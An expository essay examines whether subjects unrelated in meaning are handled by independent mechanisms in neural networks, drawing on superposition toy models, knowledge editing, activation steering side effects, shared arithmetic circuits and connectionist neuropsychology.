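# Does semantic unrelatedness imply mechanistic independence in neural networks?

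## What is the inference, and what would independence mean?

In the study of neural networks, *mechanistic independence* is the property that a given kind of change to the machinery behind one behaviour leaves another behaviour unchanged. *Semantic relatedness* is how close two subjects are in meaning to people. The first is a fact about a machine and the second a fact about language, but people who modify language models often pass from one to the other. A developer who corrects a model's answer about the president of Mexico does not expect its answers about photosynthesis to move. Written out, the reasoning has three steps:

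1. Subjects A and B are unrelated in meaning.
2. So the model handles A and B with different machinery.
3. So a change aimed at A leaves behaviour on B alone.

Step 2 needs a further premise, for instance that training sorts a network's contents by meaning. Step 3 also needs one, because a change to the machinery for A can affect other parts of the network, and the machinery for B may depend on those parts. An *off-target effect* is a change in behaviour outside the subject that an intervention was aimed at. It can result from a failure at either step.

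### What there is inside a network to change

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a number, its *weight*. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes on the result, called its *activation*. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

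A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which together define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A property of the input, such as being in French, often corresponds to a *direction* in that space rather than to a single neuron. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. Such a property is called a *feature*, and several directions together span a *subspace*.

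Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce an error E. The *gradient* is the direction in weight space in which a small step increases E fastest. Training steps in the opposite direction, changing each weight w by −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the step size. *Fine-tuning* applies the same rule to an already trained model, using a smaller, chosen dataset. The rule has no term for an example's subject. It changes a weight to lower the error on the current examples, and the network then uses the new value for every other input that passes through that weight.

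In a chapter on neural-network models of brain damage in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) took a half-trained network that maps spelling to sound and followed its error on the word "tint" while training it further on one other word at a time. Training on "dint" lowered the error. Training on "pint" raised it, because the weight changes that suit the long vowel of "pint" are wrong for "tint". Training on "comb", which started from the same error as "pint", had little effect. The "comb" result is not good evidence for the inference, because "pint" is also unrelated to "tint" in meaning and did interfere. The interference came from a similar spelling with a different vowel sound, since the network handled only spelling and sound.

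Researchers measure relatedness in meaning by asking people to rate pairs of words or by using text embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual score for two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In some embedding models, unrelated sentences can score well above 0, so the cosine is better for ranking pairs than for deciding whether a single pair is unrelated. The embedding model is also usually a different network from the one someone wants to edit.

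### Where practice relies on the inference

*Knowledge editing* is a direct change to a model's weights meant to replace one stored fact with another. Researchers check that the model gives the new answer, even when the question is rephrased, and then compute a locality score on unrelated questions. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a model edited on who leads Mexico should still give "Paris" as the capital of France. The score remains standard, and *MuEdit* (November 2026) computes it as accuracy on samples unrelated to the edit.

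What counts as unrelated varies. *UniEdit* (2025) has a formal rule, under which a fact is "completely unrelated" to the edited one if its subject is neither the subject nor the object of the edited fact and its relation is a different one. By that rule the birthplace of Mexico's previous president is completely unrelated to the identity of the current one. (The benchmark also has separate, harder tests for facts that do share a subject or an object with the edit.)

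Editors test step 3 with a locality score, but they still rely on step 3 when they choose which questions to include. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) defines locality as agreement between the edited and original models on all inputs outside the edit's scope. It notes that the set of such inputs can be too large to test, or infinite, so methods fix a range of inputs in advance. That range can represent everything else the model can do only if the untested subjects behave like the tested ones.

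*Unlearning*, which aims to remove a subject or ability from a trained model, is set up the same way. Developers commonly pair a "forget set" of examples to remove with a "retain set" from outside the subject, which they use to preserve the model's other behaviour or to check it afterwards. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) states that after a fact is erased, the model should fail on the original question and closely related ones but still answer unrelated ones.

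After fine-tuning a model, a developer may retest it mainly on the subject of the training. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) documents an example. OpenAI had trained codex-1, a version of its o3 model, on real coding tasks. It had already assessed o3 for dangerous capabilities, and it wrote that the extra data improved codex-1's style and safety "without substantially changing its frontier capability profile". As evidence, it cited similar performance on, "e.g.", SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. To infer from a coding score that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology has stayed the same, one must also assume that training on code does not affect that knowledge. The "e.g." means OpenAI may have had other results that it did not publish. It also tested well beyond coding by rerunning refusal tests in 13 categories, such as hate and self-harm, and codex-1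 scored within 0.04 of o3 in every one.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covered the next coding model, GPT-5-Codex. It reported significantly better results on new tests of cybersecurity, which is closely related to coding. For biological and chemical risk, which is distant from coding, it carried over GPT-5's "High" rating without new tests. Carrying over a high rating is the safer way to use the assumption, though, since an error would most likely leave unnecessary safeguards in place.

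European law has a similar rule. Under *Recital 109* of the EU AI Act, the obligations of someone who modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example to documenting the change and any new training data. The recital only divides duties and does not address side effects, but the division works best if a modification has few effects beyond what it was meant to change.

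### Four senses of independence

"Different machinery" in step 2 can mean several things.

- *Disjoint changed weights*: the weights altered by a change to A and those altered by a change to B have no member in common.
- *Disjoint active neurons*: no neuron is active both on inputs about A and on inputs about B.
- *Separable subspaces*: one subspace of the activations matters for A and another for B, so that deleting either spares the other subject, even if every neuron takes part in both.
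- *Behavioural independence*: under a stated intervention on A, answers about B stay the same, within a stated tolerance.

An invented network with two neurons shows that these can differ. It has one output for the right answer to a chess question and one for the right answer to a volcano question, and it gives the answer with the higher output. A chess question sets the neurons to (1, 1), and a volcano question sets them to (1, −1). The chess output is half the first neuron plus half the second, and the volcano output is half the first minus half the second.

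| Intervention | Chess question: chess output, volcano output | Volcano question: chess output, volcano output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Delete the direction (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Switch off neuron 2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Add 1 to the weight from neuron 1 to the chess output | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Add ½ to the weights from both neurons to the chess output | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both neurons are active on both subjects, so the network fails the test of disjoint neurons. It passes the test of separable subspaces, because the two directions are at right angles and deleting the chess direction doesn't change the volcano answers. But switching off neuron 2 ruins the answers on both subjects, because either question then produces (1, 0) and the outputs tie.

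The last two rows are about weights. Raising a single weight can strengthen the chess answer, but volcano questions then end in a tie. Strengthening the volcano answer by raising the weight from neuron 1 to the volcano output has the same effect on chess questions. The two edits change different weights, yet each one alone damages the other subject. Spreading the chess edit over two weights strengthens the chess answer just as much without harming the volcano answer. The number of weights an edit changes is therefore a poor guide to how far its effects reach.

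Disjoint neurons don't guarantee independence either. Suppose a chess question activates only neuron 1, a volcano question activates only neuron 2, and each neuron feeds only its own output with a weight of 1. Fine-tuning on chess could still add a constant of 2 to the chess output for every input, since most networks have such adjustable constants. A volcano question would then produce a chess output of 2 and a volcano output of 1, so the network would give the chess answer even though the volcano neuron hadn't changed.

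Trained networks show such gaps too. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for a *double dissociation*, where disabling part A impairs only task A and disabling part B impairs only task B. In one type of small recurrent network, for two tasks with no computation in common, their score was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons and 0.37 to 0.47 when they were subspaces. Whether two subjects are independent can therefore be answered only for a specified intervention on the network.

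### A guarantee or a likelihood

The inference also has a strict version and a weaker one. Under the strict version, unrelatedness in meaning guarantees mechanistic independence, so a single clean counterexample refutes it. Few people would defend the strict version if asked, but a test plan that covers only the subject a network was trained on relies on something close to it.

The evidential claim is that unrelatedness makes independence more likely:

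P(B changes | change to A, A and B unrelated) < P(B changes | change to A, A and B related).

Individual counterexamples do not refute this, because it depends on how often unrelated subjects change, how large the changes are, and how both compare with the figures for related subjects. Measuring size requires a tolerance, since nearly any fine-tuning shifts a model's output probabilities slightly everywhere, and without one every subject would count as changed.

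The evidential claim could be true and still give poor protection against undetected damage. Suppose a model covers 10,000 unrelated subjects and an edit damages one in a thousand of them, or ten in total. A tester who checks 100 at random has about a 90% chance of missing all ten and reporting no damage.

### The same dispute about brains

Neuropsychologists debated a version of this argument decades earlier. They study patients with brain damage to infer how the healthy mind is organised. If one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another shows the reverse, they traditionally conclude that the tasks have separate modules. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, challenged the "locality" assumption behind this inference, which is that the undamaged parts of the system keep working as they did before the damage. (In language model editing, "locality"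 instead refers to a property that researchers measure.) She examined disorders affecting knowledge of living things, the shifting of visual attention and the overt recognition of faces, and argued that dropping the assumption led to a more plausible account of the normal mind in each case.

The first of them rests on a simulation. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of animals and plants but keep their knowledge of objects, and a few show the opposite pattern, which suggests a separate store for each category. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A computational model of semantic memory impairment*, built a network without these stores. Its semantic memory had 60 visual units and 20 functional units, which represented what a thing does or is used for. To set the proportions, they had students underline visual and functional words in dictionary definitions. The ratio of visual to functional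 words was 7.7 to 1 for living things and 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. In the network, living things therefore used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and nonliving things used 9.4 and 6.7.

Damage to the visual units impaired the naming and matching of living things more than nonliving things, while damage to the functional units impaired only nonliving things. When Farah and McClelland damaged only the visual units, the intact functional units also had incorrect activations, especially for living things. This happened because the few functional units representing living things could not reach their correct values without input from the visual units. The result fits the fact that some of the patients had also lost nonvisual knowledge, such as which animal provides wool.

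The simulation shows that a lesion in one part of a network can change how an undamaged part works, and that this is enough to reproduce the pattern seen in the patients. It cannot show that the patients' brains worked this way, because Farah and McClelland built in the visual and functional pools by hand and trained the network on 20 random patterns. Farah also did not claim that damage always spreads. In *More interactions on the interactive brain* (1997), she complained that critics had mistaken the modest claim that modularity does not always hold for the claim that it never holds.

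Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, challenged the inference from double dissociation to modules. His network pronounced written words by way of their meaning, and he gave concrete words more semantic features than abstract ones. As Bullinaria explains, the extra features made concrete words depend more on "clean-up" connections, which pull a rough pattern of meaning towards a correct one, while abstract words depended more on the direct path from the letters. Cutting connections on the direct path mostly hurt abstract words, and cutting the clean-up connections mostly hurt concrete words. Two real patients show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. Yet the network had no component dedicated to either kind of word.

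Bullinaria accepts the result but disputes whether the two lesion sites should be called modules, since they contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. He also warns more generally that in small networks a single neuron can contribute so much to the processing that it acts as a module. In his simulations with Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations of that kind became single dissociations as the networks grew more distributed.

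Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried again using a network with only a layer for letters and a layer for meanings. They damaged 100 copies of it to simulate patients. Random cuts between letters and meanings left some copies worse on abstract words and others worse on concrete words, so one lesion site produced both halves of a double dissociation. Cuts among the meaning units produced only concrete deficits, which they interpreted as a partial division of labour that nobody had designed. Their standard was loose, however, because they counted any unequal impairment, and random variation around equal impairment would produce a few cases in each direction.

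Chater concluded that double dissociation cannot, as a general principle, reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. A double dissociation can therefore be some evidence of that structure in a particular case, but not proof of it.

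## How can unrelated concepts share neurons and directions?

The chess and volcano network had two neurons and two subjects, so the subjects' directions could be at right angles. A language model has to represent far more properties of text than any of its layers has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. *Superposition* means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. It is the leading explanation for *polysemantic neurons*, which respond to several features with no obvious common meaning.

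The standard account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data. They knew every feature in the data because they had defined the features themselves.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is high the features are *sparse*, so any one of them is absent from most inputs, much as volcanoes are absent from most sentences. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

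h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i in the compressed layer h. The network reconstructs feature i by taking the dot product of h with that column and adding a constant, bᵢ. The ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features that Elhage and colleagues marked as important.

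Substituting the first line into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The diagonal entries of the n-by-n matrix WᵀW show how strongly each feature contributes to its own reading. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, which is how far the reading of i moves when feature j has the value 1. When i and j differ, this movement is *interference*, the effect that activating or changing one item has on another because their representations or weights overlap.

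Without the ReLU, the network kept the m most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. It did the same with the ReLU when every feature was nearly always present. As the features became sparser, the network with the ReLU began to keep extra ones, with some overlap. Storing one more feature lowers the error on every input that contains it. Overlap adds error, but the ReLU can remove much of this error when only one feature is present. Inputs with several features become rare as S rises.

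The first overlapping arrangements to appear had two features pointing in opposite directions along one line. A value of +1 represents feature A and −1 represents feature B, and the ReLU recovers either one exactly. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both.

Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the compressed layer, which makes it meaningful to ask what each neuron represents. As the features became sparser, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

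### Five features in a plane

When five equally important features were represented in two dimensions, and each was present 5% of the time, training arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1 and there is no added constant, the readings are sums of the cosines of these angles.

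| Features present, each with value 1 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only, before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 only, after the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3, before the ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3, after the ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is present alone, the ReLU sets both readings of −0.81 to zero but leaves the two neighbours at 0.31. Adding a negative constant before the ReLU can set those to zero too. If the directions have length 1.20 and the constant is −0.45, a lone feature with value 1 reads 1 and the other four read 0. But a lone feature with value 0.5 then reads only 0.28. The trained networks had a slight negative constant and slightly longer directions.

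Only about 2% of inputs contain two or more features, and those are the inputs on which the reconstruction fails badly. When features 1 and 3 are present, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent.

An intervention can make that rare case common. If someone adds 1 along the direction of feature 1 on every input, the reading of feature 3 falls from 1 to 0.19 whenever feature 3 is present at full strength. The ReLU doesn't prevent this because it only cancels negative interference with features that are absent. Deleting direction 1 from the activations also reduces the readings of the other features, to 90% of their original values for features 2 and 5 and to 35% for features 3 and 4.

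By contrast, deleting the *weights* for feature 1, by setting column 1 of W to zero, does not change how the other four features affect one another. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, relies on this property to treat each column as its own mechanism. Features whose directions overlap heavily can therefore still have separable weights, at least in a network this simple.

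### What many small overlaps add up to

A layer of 4,096 dimensions has much more room for nearly perpendicular directions. Two directions chosen at random there have an average cosine of zero and a typical cosine (the root mean square) of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A push of 1 along one feature therefore typically changes the reading of another by about 0.016. The squared change averages 1/4,096 per feature, so across 100,000 other features the squares sum to about 24, compared with 1 for the target feature itself.

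No arrangement of the directions avoids this overlap. If n features have directions of length 1 in d dimensions, a feature's squared overlaps with all n features, including itself, add up to at least n/d on average. The pentagon reaches this minimum of 5/2, since 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² ≈ 2.5. Elhage and colleagues use the reciprocal of this sum as the fraction of a dimension that each feature has, which is 2/5 in the pentagon. Training can change which features overlap, but it cannot bring the average below n/d.

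Whether a total of 24 does any harm depends on the later layers. If they discard each feature's reading when it falls below 0.05, a push of 1 affects only about 70 of the 100,000 features. A push of 10 raises the typical reading to 0.16 and affects about 37,000, so side effects can grow much faster than the push.

Small errors can also build up if a later neuron adds many readings together before any threshold applies. Over 1,000 features, errors of random sign mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.5, half of what a feature that was present would contribute. If the errors all have the same sign, they add up to about 12.

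Elhage and colleagues tested a related weakness by calculating which small change to the input would most damage the output. Vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant about how much this explains in practice, and said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

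Some later evidence suggests that part of the account holds in large language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that these models show strong superposition and fit the toy model's predictions quantitatively. The toy model predicts, for example, that the error from imperfect representation shrinks in proportion to 1/d, as squared overlaps between random directions do.

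Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, however, that real features often form clusters rather than being spread evenly, and that a push towards a cluster changes many readings at once. They define *collateral damage* as the average squared change along all feature directions other than the target, which is the sum above turned into an average. Nobody can list every feature of a large model, so they estimate this average from how activations vary on a sample of text.

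In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, the correlation between this damage and accuracy was below −0.9 across six benchmarks. A stronger push would both increase the damage and lower accuracy, so the correlation alone does not show that overlap caused the errors.

### Which features end up overlapping

If training affects which features overlap, it also affects whether we can infer separate mechanisms from unrelated meanings. When Elhage and colleagues varied which features occurred together, features that tended to appear in the same inputs ended up at right angles if there was room and close together if there wasn't. Features that never appeared together tended to overlap, usually with a negative cosine. This makes sense because overlap does the most harm when both features are present.

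Subjects that are unrelated in meaning seldom come up in the same passage. By this logic, overlapping their representations should cause little interference, and training may separate volcanoes from chess less than it separates volcanoes from earthquakes. Unrelatedness would then be a reason to expect shared neurons or directions rather than independence. This is only a suggestion, since the toy features have no meanings and closeness in meaning differs from appearing together.

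Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found something similar in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they labelled as very preliminary. They made two sets of 100 features, and each input contained features from only one set. The entries of WᵀW varied more for pairs of features from different sets than for pairs from the same set, and some of the cross-set entries were large and negative.

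In another experiment, they trained two networks on the same kind of data, with 100 independent features in 20 dimensions, but from different random starting points. The useful entries agreed across the two networks, but the interference entries did not. If language models behaved like this, the same intervention would have side effects on different subjects in each model, and studying one model would not show researchers where to look for side effects in another. But features in real text are not independent. Elhage and colleagues found that co-occurrence patterns strongly influence which features share space, so models trained on similar text could have similar overlaps.

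### Overlapping features with unlike meanings

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for such overlaps in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They found features with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here of 32,768 features. They defined the overlap of two features as the cosine between their directions. To measure how related two features were in meaning, they had a language model write a short description of each and took the cosine between text embeddings of the descriptions.

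Most overlaps were small. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of pairs of dictionary directions had an overlap below 0.1. But about 98% of random pairs would fall below 0.1 in a layer of that width (512 dimensions), so the dictionary had many more overlaps of 0.1 or above than chance would produce.

Gong and colleagues' main experiment used 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2-Small. For each target, they chose other features whose descriptions were dissimilar to the target's and whose overlap with it ranged from near 0 to above 0.4. This gave about 2,700 features in all for Pythia-70M and 7,200 for GPT-2-Small. They then gave the model unfinished sentences where a word connected with the target would fit, and added the direction of one of these features to the model's activations. They measured how far this moved the model's next-word predictions towards words that activate the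 target.

The shift grew with overlap in both models. The pattern held when the highest similarity that counted as "dissimilar" was lowered in steps from 0.40 to 0.15. Overlap also predicted the shift in regressions that controlled for the remaining similarity between the descriptions. The effects were much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. A smaller test on the deeper Gemma-2-2B gave effects between the two on the main measure, so greater depth alone cannot explain the difference.

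The method overstates the absolute size of the shifts because, for each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried a range of strengths in both directions and kept the result that moved furthest towards the target. They did this at every level of overlap, so it probably does not explain why the shifts were larger at high overlap than at low.

They also counted how many groups of similar features each neuron was strongly connected to. Over a third of these neurons had only one or two groups, while a few had more than 500. Amplifying one of the neurons with more than 500 groups changed the predictions far more than amplifying an ordinary neuron, but switching it off changed them less than switching off a neuron with fewer connections. A test that only switches neurons off would therefore not show how widely these neurons can spread an effect.

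Many of the overlaps recurred across models. Gong and colleagues examined 459,229 pairs of features that the two models shared, all with an overlap above 0.4 and a similarity in meaning below 0.2. One recurring combination paired locations with data types in programming languages. They asked two larger language models whether each pair had a less obvious connection, and at least one of these larger models found a plausible connection for only 27.7% of the pairs.

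In a second test, a language model was given a high-overlap pair and a low-overlap pair with the same similarity score and asked which was more related. It chose the high-overlap pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Embeddings of short descriptions evidently miss some relations, so a few of the "unrelated" pairs were related. The models still found no connection in most of the "unrelated" pairs.

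Gong and colleagues also used the shared pairs to construct directions for two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. These directions moved predictions towards targets such as locations, names and emotions. This is weaker evidence that the overlaps themselves recur in larger models, because the directions came from gradients rather than a dictionary, and in the small models the effect of gradient directions hardly depended on overlap.

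Still, interference recurs across the two small models, which is evidence against it being purely accidental. We would expect this recurrence if shared patterns in text shaped the overlaps, but we had no reason to expect it from the toy networks with independent features.

### Are the features real, and are they unrelated?

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the features of a sparse autoencoder are partly arbitrary, and they cite work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. A different dictionary of features would give different pairs and different overlaps. This objection weakens the counts more than the causal result, because adding the direction shifted the predictions regardless of how the direction is labeled. It also raises doubt about whether a feature's description captures everything the feature responds to, and therefore whether two features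 with unlike descriptions are really unlike.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, give a more specific reason for doubt, which is that a neuron active for both lending and rivers may just be detecting the word "bank". They used 407 words with two distinct senses to compare neuron activity between pairs of sentences in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Some pairs had the same word in different senses, and others had different words with the same sense. In all nine models, neuron activity overlapped more when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the influence of the word form weakened in later layers but did not disappear.

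Sparse autoencoders did not fully separate the two senses of these ambiguous words. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% of the dictionary features active for the words responded about equally to both senses. The figures for GPT-2 were nearly the same with a dictionary four times as large, which suggests that a shortage of features did not cause the blending. One feature responded this way to 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on nearly half of all inputs, although its published label was about adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale.

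The 18 to 36% covers only features that were active for ambiguous words, so it does not show that a third of all polysemanticity is an illusion. After correcting the standard polysemanticity score for word form, Ait Hou and Hwa reclassified 6.5% of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged in one layer, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound and do not deny that genuine superposition exists.

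The objection also doesn't justify inferring separate mechanisms from unrelated meanings. The two senses of "bank" are unrelated, yet they share neurons. Shared spelling is another way unrelated concepts can come to share neurons, as it was for "pint" and "tint" in Bullinaria's network.

### Side effects of steering

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken some behaviour without changing the weights. It is the equivalent, in a real model, of pushing along one feature in the pentagon. Researchers have measured its off-target effects on a fairly large scale.

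Style and factual knowledge are one of the clearest cases. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic, using a commercial tool that picks out sparse autoencoder features for a requested style and changes their values. On 171 exam questions from 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Asking for the same styles in the prompt did not lower accuracy in either model.

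The loss of accuracy varied greatly with the style. In the smaller model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 61%, while steering towards "educational" cut it to 25%. The models may still have known some of the facts they were marked wrong on, because many steered answers were incoherent, and Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required marker.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader survey of 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour they could control reliably, weakly enough to keep the text coherent, and had another language model score all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions moved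 the scores by only about 0.007 points.

The random direction in that last result changed almost nothing, even though a random direction has, on average, the same total squared overlap with a layer's features as in the calculation that gave 24. At these strengths, many small, scattered overlaps therefore seem to be mostly harmless, which is consistent with the threshold argument. The side effects probably come from something more organised.

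Ong and colleagues found such organisation. A single pattern, running roughly from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Many of the 67 behaviours are also related in meaning, such as being concise and explaining in depth, so the 33 to 50% is not a rate for unrelated subjects. Even so, the similarity of the behaviours' written descriptions was a poor guide to which ones changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the measured side effects.

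Overlap between the steering directions predicted side effects better, but it explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that cosine similarity, which measures the overlap, is symmetric, while side effects need not be. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made the answers less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

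Directions at right angles are not guaranteed to be independent either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086, but steering one trait still changed others. The paper attributes this to several distinct steering vectors leading to the same overall behaviour. The three-step inference fails here at step 3.

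Side effects can also be modest. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" overlapped, but steering towards "nervous" changed "careless" only 18% as much as it changed "nervous". That would be targeted enough for many purposes. By contrast, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering meant to reduce social stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

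How strongly a model is steered accounts for part of this spread. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling behaviour in two Gemma-2 models, on measures including language quality, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Methods that were more effective at their targets generally had larger side effects. Any steering method that had a stronger target effect than a well-written prompt also had larger side effects overall.

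Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tasks it was not aimed at. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these gains disappeared or became losses. General disruption would have the same effect in either direction, so they attribute the changes to specific connections between the steered concept and the other tasks.

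## Can two tasks interfere when training changes different weights?

Unrelated subjects can overlap because of superposition, but also because they may need the same operation. For example, predicting the next number in a bibliography or in a table of star positions may require addition, and a network that has learned to add can use the same mechanism for both. Changing that mechanism could then affect every subject that depends on it.

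### Addition outside arithmetic

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the rough size of the sum while others computed its last digit. One of the last-digit features was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it made answers ending in 5 more likely.

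The same feature was active in texts that contain no sums. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The latest had started at minute 6, and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. Another was a business table in which a cost rose by a fixed amount each month. A third was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

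That swap is good evidence that the citation depended on the addition feature. It doesn't show how common such reuse is, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those.

A second example, this time with actual neurons, comes from an open model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computed 6 + 8 = 14 and converted 14 to February in later layers, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

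Researchers traced the computation of sums to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. Ordinary addition used all 28, and questions about months, weekdays and hours used subsets of them, though hours also used one extra neuron. Switching off the 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer only cut it to 86%.

A question about months is related to addition in what the model has to compute, since it asks for a sum. But the usual measures of relatedness compare what two texts are about, so a tester who picks "unrelated" questions by subject will not notice that a calendar question and a bibliography both depend on addition.

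### Shared parts can do different work

Sharing is easiest to find among large parts. A language model's layers contain blocks of neurons and *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts of five models that mattered most to each of six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They then switched off each task's parts in turn and tested the models on all six tasks.

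When the parts were whole heads and whole blocks of neurons, switching off a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's set. A second method of finding the parts gave a difference of 5.4 points. With individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so the damage was much more specific to the task. In one model, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six tasks were entire blocks of neurons, which most tasks can be expected to need. A drawback of using individual neurons is that those recurring in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example.

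A part that two tasks share may also do a different job in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which of the points A, B and C had arrows between them. One task was to say whether the path from A to B to C existed, and the other was to say whether an arrow ran directly from A to C. In one small model, changing the question while keeping the facts the same more than doubled the influence of an early head on a later one. In two larger models, they added a vector to an early layer to switch which fact the model used, and the same heads then responded to the other fact. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that unrelated tasks often use distinct heads, and that a head used in several tasks may produce different outputs in each. A list of shared parts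 can therefore show where interference is possible, but not how large it will be or whether it will do harm.

### Attention heads for word relations

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, measured how sharing between tasks varies with their relatedness. They studied how an earlier statement in a prompt can distract a model. If a prompt begins "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and then asks for the capital of China, the model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Earlier work had found attention heads that cause this and concluded that they were largely specific to one type of question.

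Zheng and Shi grouped 19 relations, such as country and capital or animal and kind, into four families. For each relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal best reversed the distraction. They then tested the effect of removing those heads on every other relation. Removing heads found on one relation reversed 84% of the distraction, on average, in relations from a different family. It reversed 96% in other relations of the same family and 140% in the original relation, where it overshot.

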